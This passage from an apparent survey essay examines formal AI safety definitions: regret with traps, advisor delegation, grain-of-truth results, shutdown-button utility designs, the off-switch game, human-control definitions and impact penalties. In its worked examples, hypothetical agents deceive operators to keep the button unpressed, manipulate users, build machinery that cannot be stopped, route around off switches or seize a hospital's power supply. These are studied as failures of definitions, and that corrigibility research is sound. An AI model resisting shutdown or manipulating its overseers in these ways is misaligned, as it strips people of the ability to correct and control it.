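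Under the changed definition, regret can be low even after a disaster. Suppose the agent is in environment A for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps and takes b at the first step. It loses 10 units of reward in the first episode. In the other 999 episodes, the best available policy would also get nothing, so they add no regret. The total regret is 10, although the agent has missed 10,000 units of reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind, in sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they explore at random. Leike and Hutter have the same complaint about the last condition in their review, since an agent can approach the best possible value by entering a trap where that value is very low.

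The no-trap theorems are not vacuous, since environments without traps exist, but they don't apply to Kosoy's examples of controlling a spaceship or performing surgery. They also wouldn't apply to the shutdown example if blocking the button counts as a mistake, because the agent can never leave the blocked state.

### Asking an advisor

Kosoy allows traps and gives the agent an advisor. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor, and then sees which action was taken and what happened. The advisor need not be good at the task, but it must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have a probability greater than some fixed ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

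The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. Its algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follow the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take the same action here under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
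3. Update the probabilities after each step, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the pair of environments above, the advisor takes only a in environment A and only b in environment B. Neither action passes the check at first, so the agent delegates. If the advisor takes a, the agent drops environment B from its list and takes a from then on. This one delegation reduces the agent's regret from at least 1/2 in one of the environments to 0 in both.

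Kosoy proves a general bound for an agent that discounts rewards by a factor γ at each step, and so plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The agent's regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on its regret halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles. The agent therefore needs help on a smaller share of its steps as it plans further ahead.

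An agent that delegates every step to such an advisor can still have high regret, so the result is not trivial in that way. Kosoy checks this with a case in which no action does lasting harm. One of ten slot machines pays 1 each time, and the others pay nothing. An advisor who picks machines at random meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have a value of 0.1 and a regret of 0.9, no matter how far ahead it planned.

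The result covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the true hypothesis must be on the list. Other things being equal, 100 times as many hypotheses make the bound more than 1,000 times as large, which weakens the guarantee. The designer also has to tune the algorithm to a planning horizon in advance. Most importantly, the advisor must never make a fatal mistake in any state. That is a demanding requirement for a surgeon, and probably a more demanding one for someone who supervises an AI system in unfamiliar situations.

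### Guarantees for the worst case

In the simplest form of infra-Bayesian theory, the agent considers a set of environments without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the set. If the true environment is in the set, the agent is guaranteed at least that value, even if it doesn't know which environment is the true one.

This seems to be a reason to make the set as large as possible. The table shows what happens as the set grows, using the two environments above and one that Leike and Hutter call hell, in which the reward is always 0.

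| Environments in the set | Highest worst-case value | Policies that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Always take a |
| A and B | 1/2 | Toss a coin for the first action and repeat it if it pays |
| A, B and hell | 0 | All |

The last row holds for any set that includes hell. Every policy has a value of 0 in hell, and no value is negative, so the worst-case value of every policy is 0. All policies therefore tie, and the theory permits any of them. The guarantee is that the agent's value will be at least 0, which is true by definition.

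The set of all environments includes hell, where the reward is always 0, so every policy's guaranteed value over that set is 0. Limiting the set to computable environments does not help, because hell is computable, as Leike and Hutter point out. Removing only hell does not help either. The set would still include environments that always give a reward of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so no policy could guarantee any value above 0.

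The agent could minimise its worst-case regret instead. Hell would then not affect the choice of policy, since every policy has zero regret there, but every policy would still have a regret of at least 1/2 in environment A or B. In either version, the guarantee is useful only because the designer has excluded some environments, and the designer needs a reason to think that the real environment is not one of those excluded.

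### Beliefs that include the truth

Kosoy's bound and the worst-case guarantee both require the true environment to be among those the agent considers. This requirement is harder to meet when the environment contains other agents that are also trying to predict this one.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) discusses a theorem of this kind, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. Several players play the same game repeatedly. Each player plays the best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies and updates those beliefs after every round. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use (a "grain of truth"), play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

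The theorem requires a class of strategies for the players to have beliefs about. The class must also contain the players' best responses to those beliefs. Otherwise, players who act optimally will use strategies that the others consider impossible.

Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to any beliefs about their members. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in a given round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. But Leike and colleagues note that the class loses this property if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added. For instance, a player who has defected and been punished might do better to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing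 tit-for-tat and will cooperate in return, but none of the original strategies cooperates after defecting.

Larger classes run into other problems:

- *All strategies.* There are uncountably many, so no player can give each one a positive probability.
- *All computable strategies.* Players can give each of these a positive probability, but the best response is usually not computable. If one player's program predicts the other by running the other's program, and the other does the same, neither ever finishes.

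Players can also meet the condition in a way that defeats its purpose. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that one can take any Nash equilibrium and make each player certain of the others' strategies from the start. The players' beliefs are then true and their responses optimal, but they learn nothing. Making the theorem useful therefore required a class broad enough for learning to matter, and several impossibility results suggested that there might not be one. By Wyeth and colleagues' count, researchers took 22 years to find it.

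The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs, including ones that also query the oracle. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle returns "yes" if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

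The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

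The same mechanism lets players predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player's program asks the oracle which side the other is more likely to show and plays the best response. If the second player were more likely to show heads, the first would always show heads, and the second would then always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming tails is more likely leads to a similar contradiction. So both must show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

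The class of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out includes every computable strategy. It also includes the best responses, because a program can use the oracle to find out which of two actions has the higher expected value, with a random answer if they tie. It also contains a strategy that mixes all the others, which can represent a player's initial beliefs about an opponent. Players who start with these beliefs meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition.

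Leike and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists. No program can compute one exactly, but a program can produce guesses that converge to one. Nobody can tell how close any given guess is.

The argument that this met Kalai and Lehrer's condition also had to be corrected. Leike and colleagues had stated in their 2016 paper that the 1993 theorem applied immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three researchers who wrote that paper, write that it neither fully correctly formulated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They construct the class of strategies explicitly and prove convergence for any computable repeated game, but still assume that all players consult the same oracle.

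It also assumes that the players know which game they are playing. Without that knowledge, Bayesian players can fail to learn even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, as Leike and colleagues show with matching pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so one wins two thirds of the rounds and the other wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each starts with a strong belief that departing from its own pattern would lead to a reward of 0 forever. Neither tests this belief, so neither finds out that it is false.

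Leike and colleagues prove that players in unknown games can reach an approximate equilibrium by using Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. Players then explore enough to discover that an imagined trap is harmless, but they can also fall into a real trap. The theorem would still hold if they did, because it compares each player only with the best response still available.

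## Which safety definitions exclude too little, demand too much or assume the wrong setting?

A definition that some agents meet and others fail can still pick out the wrong agents. Most of the known examples come from work on corrigibility, an agent's acceptance of correction and shutdown. Researchers have spent about a decade testing proposed definitions of corrigibility, including their own, against small invented cases.

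### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what utility function to give an agent that has a shutdown button. They assumed that the programmers already have two functions. One, U_N, describes the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

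1. If somebody presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10, the operators have a 50 per cent chance of pressing, and the agent can deceive them into never pressing, which lowers its utility by 1. With a reward of 4, honesty is worth 7 and deception 9, so the agent deceives them. With a reward of 15, honesty is worth 12.5, but the agent could get 15 by provoking the operators into pressing. Soares and colleagues warn that such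 an agent might deliberately cause harm to get itself shut down. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change, for example because it wins a lottery.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an AI indifferent to whether its overseers destroy it. Soares and colleagues adapt this idea by adjusting the payment to whatever the agent does first. After a first action a, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

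f(a) = (expected U_N without a press, given a) − (expected U_S with a press, given a).

The correction f gives the two cases equal expected value, so the agent will not give up anything just to change the probability of a press. It will also shut down after a press, because by then f is fixed and only U_S affects the choice.

### What indifference allows

Suppose the agent is about to write software for heavy machinery. Making the machinery respond to the shutdown button reduces task value by 1 unit, but leaving it unresponsive would be a disaster if somebody pressed the button. The following numbers are invented.

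| | Machinery stops on command | Machinery cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 99 | 100 |
| U_S with a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| U in either case | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machinery that nobody can stop, because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how great the damage, so utility indifference fails condition 4 entirely.

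It also fails conditions 2 and 3. Before any press, the agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, but the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button then stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The agent therefore arranges to be shut down whenever the coin lands tails. It would also remove any existing arm that pressed the button on heads.

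Indifference to the button is too weak as a definition of corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues found by checking their proposal against the list of conditions. The first fault would have shown up if they had checked a sanity property, namely that the agent should be willing to give up 1 unit of task value to keep its machinery stoppable. But that property makes sense only in a model that includes machinery. In their first model, utility after a press depended only on the agent's own last action, so the model could not represent anything else that kept running. The model behind D3 likewise could not represent copies of the agent.

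The five conditions may also be too strict. If condition 5 means that the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button, the agent can't use any extra resources to keep its machinery stoppable. Condition 4 may require it to use them, and in that case no agent can meet both conditions. Soares and colleagues point out this tension and leave open how much the agent should use. They don't accept "whatever it takes", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

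In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) disputes condition 3, arguing that an AI that wants to be shut down and can reach its own off-button will press it. If such an AI found a way to escape human control, it would therefore shut down instead of harming people. Goldstein accepts that the AI would have a reason to manipulate people if it couldn't reach the button, but considers this less serious than Soares and colleagues do. No formal check can settle this disagreement, because it is about what people should want from the agent.

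### Plausible requirements that conflict

Soares and colleagues had shown that particular formulas fail. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved more general theorems about agents that face a shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes several of his assumptions. The agent's preferences do not depend on which other options are available, are transitive, and satisfy a weakened form of the independence axiom, a standard condition on choices between lotteries. The agent also plans by backward induction, working out its last choice first. Under Thornley's conditions, the agent acts on its overall preferences between the results, so it prevents shutdown if it expects to achieve more by continuing to run and causes shutdown if it expects to do better by being off.

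An agent that is to leave the button alone should therefore not prefer either result. Three outcomes are enough to show why this is difficult:

- S: somebody shuts the agent down early.
- A: the agent runs to the end and makes ten deliveries.
- B: the agent runs to the end and makes five deliveries.

A useful delivery agent prefers A to B. To have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button, it would have to be indifferent between shutdown (S) and each of A and B. But if A is exactly as good as S, and S is exactly as good as B, then A is exactly as good as B, so the agent can't be both useful and indifferent to shutdown.

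Thornley drops completeness, the requirement that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Without it, the agent can lack a preference between S and A, and between S and B, while still preferring A to B. People's preferences can have such gaps. Somebody who can't decide between a career in law and one in music will usually still be undecided if the law firm offers another £100, whereas if they were exactly indifferent, the extra money would decide it. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences.

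Each requirement here is plausible, but together they are too strong. Thornley found this conflict by proof, where an engineer would look for it with a consistency check. The proof usefully narrows the choice of what to give up, but it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences would meet all the other conditions, such as the one about obedient machinery.

### When an uncertain robot gains by waiting

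Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the agent a reason to want the button. In their game, a robot has a plan with some value to a human. The human knows the value, but the robot does not, although its only goal is to do what is best for the human. It has three options:

- carry out the plan immediately and bypass the off switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
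- announce the plan and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will stop the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and strictly better if the robot also thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

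The result changes if the human makes mistakes. The table adds a human who makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act immediately | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, a robot that favours the plan gains by waiting only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. They don't consider it a flaw that the robot sometimes overrides the human. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers could make a robot wait more often by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence supports,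 but this would make it less useful.

### A robot with a sign error

The theorem about waiting assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are correct, apart from some honest uncertainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested what happens without that assumption. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn.)

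In Carey's example, the robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one. The risky option is worth 2 if a hidden variable θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows θ. In one robot out of ten, a programmer made a sign error, so the robot assigns the risky option a value of 54 when θ is 1. That robot always takes the risky option, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1.

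The error and the bad value of θ occur together in 5 per cent of cases, which reduces the expected reward by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95 per cent add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human recommends.

Adding an off switch partway along the risky route doesn't help. When the human orders a stop, the faulty robot compares 0 for stopping with 2 or 54 for continuing, and continues. Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule to obey the switch. The human recommends the safe option first and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the other route. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a path that avoids the switch, it will, and the expected reward is negative again.

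The off-switch theorem is correct, but it covers the wrong cases to serve as a guarantee about shutdown. People want an off switch mainly for when something else in the design has gone wrong, and the theorem assumes that this does not happen. Engineers could expose such a gap by mutating a theorem's assumptions, as they do with programs in mutation testing, and Carey did essentially that by reversing one sign.

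In another of Carey's examples, a safeguard lets the robot act independently only after it has accurately predicted the human's choices. Suppose the robot's model treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. The human always takes the good one, and the robot's predictions are perfect. The robot then starts acting independently and always takes the bad one. The safeguard can't detect this error because it compares predictions with choices using the robot's own labels. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove that module.

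### Comparing definitions of human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, expressed several definitions in one model, so that a single example could show where they differ. The agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again and either shuts down or continues. The example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking, although the user may or may not value the conversation. They compare three properties:

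- *Shutdown alignment.* The agent shuts down whenever the information available to the human implies that shutdown would be better.
- *Shutdown instructability.* The agent always obeys a shutdown request, it ensures that the human makes one whenever shutdown would be better, and shutting it down would do no harm on average.
- *Non-obstruction.* The agent does at least as well as shutting down would, even if the human's wishes and behaviour change in certain ways.

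The last clause of instructability is there to close a loophole. An agent might take over a hospital's power supply so that switching the agent off would kill patients. The human would then have good reason never to request shutdown, and the agent would meet the other two clauses without ever having to obey.

Carey and Everitt separate the first two definitions by designing a policy that satisfies one and violates the other. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It is shutdown aligned because it shuts down exactly when it should, but it is not instructable because it disobeys. If users change and simply want the chatbot to obey them, its expected value falls to −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Shutdown alignment is therefore too weak as a definition of human control. The test that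 exposes this weakness changes the human and leaves the agent unchanged, whereas the mutation tools for programs change the system.

They also prove that every instructable agent is shutdown aligned, and that an agent meets the first two clauses of instructability exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human just as reliable at requesting shutdown when needed.

Instructability still allows some behaviour that people would object to. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the overall effect were good, the human would not need to request shutdown. The definition may also demand too much, because the human must supervise the agent constantly and never miss a case where shutdown is needed.

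Carey and Everitt use the same model to test earlier methods for designing agents. In one example, utility indifference and an improved version of it both produce an agent that manipulates its operator. The operator then sometimes fails to request shutdown, and the expected result is −1/4, worse than shutting down immediately.

Another example tests an agent that learns which of three things a person wants. The agent expects a manipulated person to name the next item on the list, so it manipulates the person and picks the item before the one named. If the person still answers accurately, the agent picks the wrong item and the expected result is −2/3. An agent that asked without manipulating the person and obeyed the answer would get 2/3 whether or not manipulation changes answers.

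Carey and Everitt propose maximising the agent's task reward subject to the three clauses of instructability. Any agent this method produces meets the definition by construction. But two of the clauses refer to what is truly good for the human. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, designers who could compute that could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have little need for shutdown requests.

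### A proof that covers all five conditions

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) aims to meet the five conditions without a formula for human welfare. The assistant receives separate scores for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. It maximises the weighted sum of these five scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on one of the main safety scores.

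Nayebi proves that in a game with a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval, never disables the switch, sends only true messages and minimizes its impact. The proof holds whether or not the human is rational, because the assistant is rewarded for waiting whatever the human then does. But the assistant picks the permitted message whose effect on the human's decision scores best on the task, so it can still influence the human by choosing which truths to tell.

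Nayebi also shows that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial. Suppose the assistant's plan is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The corrigible assistant waits, gets approval and does harm. Nayebi proves a benefit only by also assuming two of Carey and Everitt's clauses, that the human requests shutdown whenever it is better and that shutdown does no harm on average.

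The theorem for several decisions needs much stronger assumptions. To meet condition 4, it assumes that every agent the assistant creates inherits the same five scores. It also requires a margin between the weights, which depends on γ, the factor by which the assistant discounts rewards at each step. The margin for low impact is less than the fourth weight, α₄. It must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all four safety weights, and that total is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are larger. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/9. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only assistants that give very little weight to future rewards. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards to allow larger values of γ.

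The theorem's bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour also grows quickly with the number of decisions. With γ = 0.1 and ten decisions, the bound multiplies the error in the learned scores by more than a billion. Unless the scores are almost perfect, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The claim about human benefit over several decisions is nearly vacuous. It requires the assistant's worst expected task value, g, to be at least B, the largest value the task can have. Since g can't exceed B, the two must be equal, and the theorem then allows no error. The guarantee applies only to a perfect assistant that gets the highest possible value at every step. Checking whether the assumptions can hold together, as Certora's tool does for rules, would reveal the problem, though here substituting the paper's own limit on task value is enough. The fault seems repairable. The proof subtracts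 B in case shutdown itself is extremely valuable, and fixing the value of shutdown at 0, as in the off-switch game, would remove that term.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker may have altered, whether it will ever violate the conditions, though simulating the agent can check a limited number of steps.

### Penalties for changing the world

Designers can also try to limit the harm from a badly specified task by penalising the agent for changing the world. One such impact measure, attainable utility preservation, is one of Nayebi's five scores. It penalises actions that make a selected range of other goals much easier or harder to achieve.

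Researchers have collected test cases for these measures from papers, blog posts and conversations. In the best-known case, the agent should complete its task without breaking a vase that its instructions do not mention. The published collection works like the suites of valid and invalid examples that engineers use to test specifications, but the person who compiled it thought it likely that at least one expected answer was wrong or at least one case made no sense.

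An agent can pass the vase test by doing nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot earns 10 for baking a loaf, which changes three things in the kitchen. Rushing earns an extra 0.5 but breaks the vase, a fourth change. The penalty is the number of changes multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

| Weight | Bake carefully | Rush and break the vase | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
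| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | −9.5 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is too weak and the robot breaks the vase. A weight of 5 makes the penalty too strong, and the vase survives only because the robot never enters the kitchen. The vase test then passes trivially, just as a requirement that every request be granted passes in a system without requests. To detect this, designers need a second test, run with the same weight, that checks whether the robot still completes its task.

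In the other case, an agent undoes its own good work. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless a robot lifts it off, which earns the robot a reward of 10. At every later step, the robot loses 0.2 if the world differs from how it would be had the robot never acted. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a difference. If 20 steps remain and the robot leaves the vase off the belt, it ends with 10 − 4 = 6. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after two steps, it ends with 10 − 0.4 = 9.6.

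The definition is wrongly scoped because its comparison assumes that the world without the robot is the one to preserve. A test that stopped when the robot earned its reward would miss this, so someone has to read the example run to the end. Theorists found the case by working out what the penalty would encourage after the task was done.

A natural fix is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back is penalized. But suppose the robot has lit a fuse. Doing nothing would then lead to an explosion, so the new penalty discourages the robot from putting the fuse out, whereas the old one encouraged it. A measure has to distinguish harmful undoing from helpful undoing, and a measure that fails one of these cases can pass a test suite that contains only the other.

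### An unwanted consequence of a theory

Researchers can also find a fault in a definition by working out its consequences. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, presents a formal decision theory for an agent whose hypotheses cover both the physical world and the computations that the world runs. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the theory rests on the view that something exists if the universe runs a particular computation anywhere, in any form. A person's mind would be one such computation. As in other infra-Bayesian theories, the agent judges each policy by the worst case that its hypotheses allow.

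The original theory implies a monotonicity principle, under which the agent can only act as if no event had negative value. Roughly, this is because a hypothesis can guarantee that a computation runs somewhere but can't guarantee that it runs nowhere. Suppose the agent gives a value of −10 to the existence of a certain suffering mind. If it creates the mind, the result is −10. If it doesn't, the worst case is that the same mind already exists elsewhere, so the result is again −10 and the agent has no reason to refrain. Positive values don't cancel in this way. Creating a happy mind worth 10 guarantees 10, while the worst case if the agent doesn't create it is 0.

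This conflicts with the common view that creating people who suffer is bad in itself. If the theory is meant to cover agents with human values, it demands too much, because it excludes every agent that would give something up to prevent such suffering. The appropriate sanity check is whether the definition implies a property it should not, in this case "the agent never gives anything up to prevent a mind from existing". Theorists found the problem by derivation, without building an agent.

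One of the theory's developers considered this the strongest objection but kept the theory as the best available guess, because every solution known at the time required accepting some strange philosophical claim. A critic replied that the problem isn't limited to physicalism, because the principle also follows from infra-Bayesianism in general under some reasonable extra assumptions. If so, the problem may come from judging policies by their worst case.

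A third response is to change the definition. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions without the monotonicity requirement. An earlier sketch of such a change replaces the old restriction on hypotheses with a weaker one. Part of the weaker restriction is, roughly, that if one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must run too.

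## How far do the practices and error rates carry over to safety definitions?

Theorists found most of the faults in the last two sections by inventing a small case and working out what a definition implied for it. Engineers check specifications in much the same way, but they usually have a system to run, a finite model to search and broad agreement about what the system should do. People writing a safety definition may have none of these. Four engineering practices carry over, but each needs something a safety definition may lack.

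| Practice | Fault it can expose | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit an agent that meets the definition | No agent can meet it | A finite model to search, or an agent simple enough for a proof |
| Prove consequences that people expect | It allows or forbids the wrong things | Agreement on what should follow |
| Test agents altered for the worse | It is too weak | A trusted agent to alter |
| Restate it in plain words without seeing the original wish | It differs from what its authors meant | A wish clear enough for comparison |

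### What the practices need

In the shutdown example, a program can find an agent that meets D2 by trying all four policies. When a theory covers every computable environment, there is no finite list to try, so somebody has to construct an agent and prove that it meets the definition. That agent is also likely to be much simpler than the systems people want to make safe. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully. People can therefore have proof that some agent meets a definition and still be unable to show that a deployed system does. The agent in the proof should also do its task, unlike the robot that spares the vase by never entering the kitchen.

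Proving consequences carries over most directly because it needs only the definition. For example, the proof that IronFleet's specification allowed a counter to reach any value after one operation did not use IronFleet's code. It is harder to agree on which consequences are wrong. If a proof showed that a definition lets an agent press its own off-button, Soares and colleagues would count that against the definition, but Goldstein would not.

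Mutation testing is harder to carry over to safety definitions. *SWE-Proof* can test its specifications on mutants because it starts from real software faults and has the correct repair, the faulty version and the project's own tests for each. AI auditors write additional correct and faulty versions, each labelled with the verdict it should receive. Nobody has a known safe version of an advanced AI agent to start from. Researchers can alter a toy agent instead, as Carey did by reversing one sign in a robot's reward, but they learn only how the definition handles faults in toy agents.

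*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs no reference program, only sample inputs with the right answers. For each input, a tool searches for a different answer that the specification would also accept. One task was to decide whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list, such as 3, 1, 2. The draft specification required only that the list have this form if the program answers "true". The tool found that the specification also accepted the wrong answer, "false", for the list 1, 2, 3, so a program that always answered "false" would pass. Tests of this kind exposed defects in roughly 10 per cent of the reference specifications in two published benchmarks.

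This test works because each list has only one right answer. But a safety definition should allow many agents, since there are many ways to do a job and still accept shutdown. If a search finds an unexpected agent that meets the definition, someone still has to judge whether it is acceptable.

Blind restatement is good at catching slips, such as a condition applied to the wrong end of a list. It is less likely to catch an omission that the informal wish shares. A reader who had never seen the designers' wish might restate D1 as "whenever somebody presses the button, the agent is halted at the next step". That sounds like the wish, "the agent shuts down when told to", but neither sentence requires the agent to leave the button working.

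A stricter version asks two people or two AI models to formalise the same text separately, then checks whether the results agree. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies this to eligibility rules. One model writes a formal condition, another writes a program from its own reading of the rules, and Dafny checks that the two match. In one case, the second model's program called the first model's condition, so the proof succeeded without an independent reading. Excluding that case lowered the agreement rate for that pair of models from 14.3 to 13.2 per cent. Two teams formalising "corrigible" would need a rule against borrowing each other's definitions and a common formal model in which to compare those definitions. Carey and Everitt had to build such a model before they could show where definitions of human control differ.

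### What a borrowed error rate can and cannot tell

Suppose a safety definition consists of ten properties. In IBM's first verification runs, about 20 per cent of formulas held trivially, and engineers found problems with about 10 per cent of the rest. If each of the ten properties independently had a 20 per cent chance of being trivial, the chance that at least one was trivial would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent.

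A property would avoid both kinds of problem with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance that none of the ten was flawed would be

0.72¹⁰ ≈ 4 per cent.

This calculation illustrates how quickly modest error rates add up over a list of properties, but it is not an estimate for any actual safety definition. IBM's figures come from first drafts, whereas some safety definitions have been through years of criticism. The figures also include faults in the chip design and in the model of its environment. A definition in a research paper has no accompanying design, which removes that source of error but also means there are no design failures that might reveal errors in the definition.

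It is also doubtful that the flaws are independent. One mistake in a model, such as leaving out all requests, can make several properties trivial at once. In the extreme case, where either all ten properties are trivial or none is, the chance of at least one trivial property would be 20 per cent instead of 89, although each property is as likely to be trivial as before. If all flaws occurred together in this way, the chance of a flawless list would be 72 per cent instead of 4.

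The choice of rate matters just as much. The table applies the same calculation to four of the rates reported earlier, again assuming independence.

| Source of the rate | Share with errors | Chance that ten are all free of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, first verification runs | 28% | 4% |
| *Annals* theorems, before the AI audit | 22% | 8% |
| *AuXSpec*, after tests and AI review | 7% | 48% |
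| Bosch requirements, after informal review | about 0.5% | 95% |

The last figure is high partly because the check at Bosch covered only one kind of error. The rates are also based on different units, since one theorem from the *Annals* may contain many conditions that IBM would have counted separately.

The definitions from agent theory do not provide a better estimate of the error rate. Nearly all those described in the last two sections had some fault, but they were included because someone had found one.

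### When a search finds the gap

An error in a specification does harm only if the system does something harmful that the error allows. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate a verified property only if its developers make two matching mistakes: a bug in the implementation, and an error in the specification or verifier that hides the bug. They think this redundancy helps explain why they found no protocol bugs in the three systems they studied. The gap in IronFleet's specification, for example, did no harm because the code removed duplicate requests anyway.

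Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers get one component in ten wrong and the specification would miss one such mistake in ten. If the two kinds of error are independent, one component in a hundred is wrong and still passes. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic for backup systems, where two components that each fail at most once in n uses will fail together at most once in n² uses if their failures are independent.

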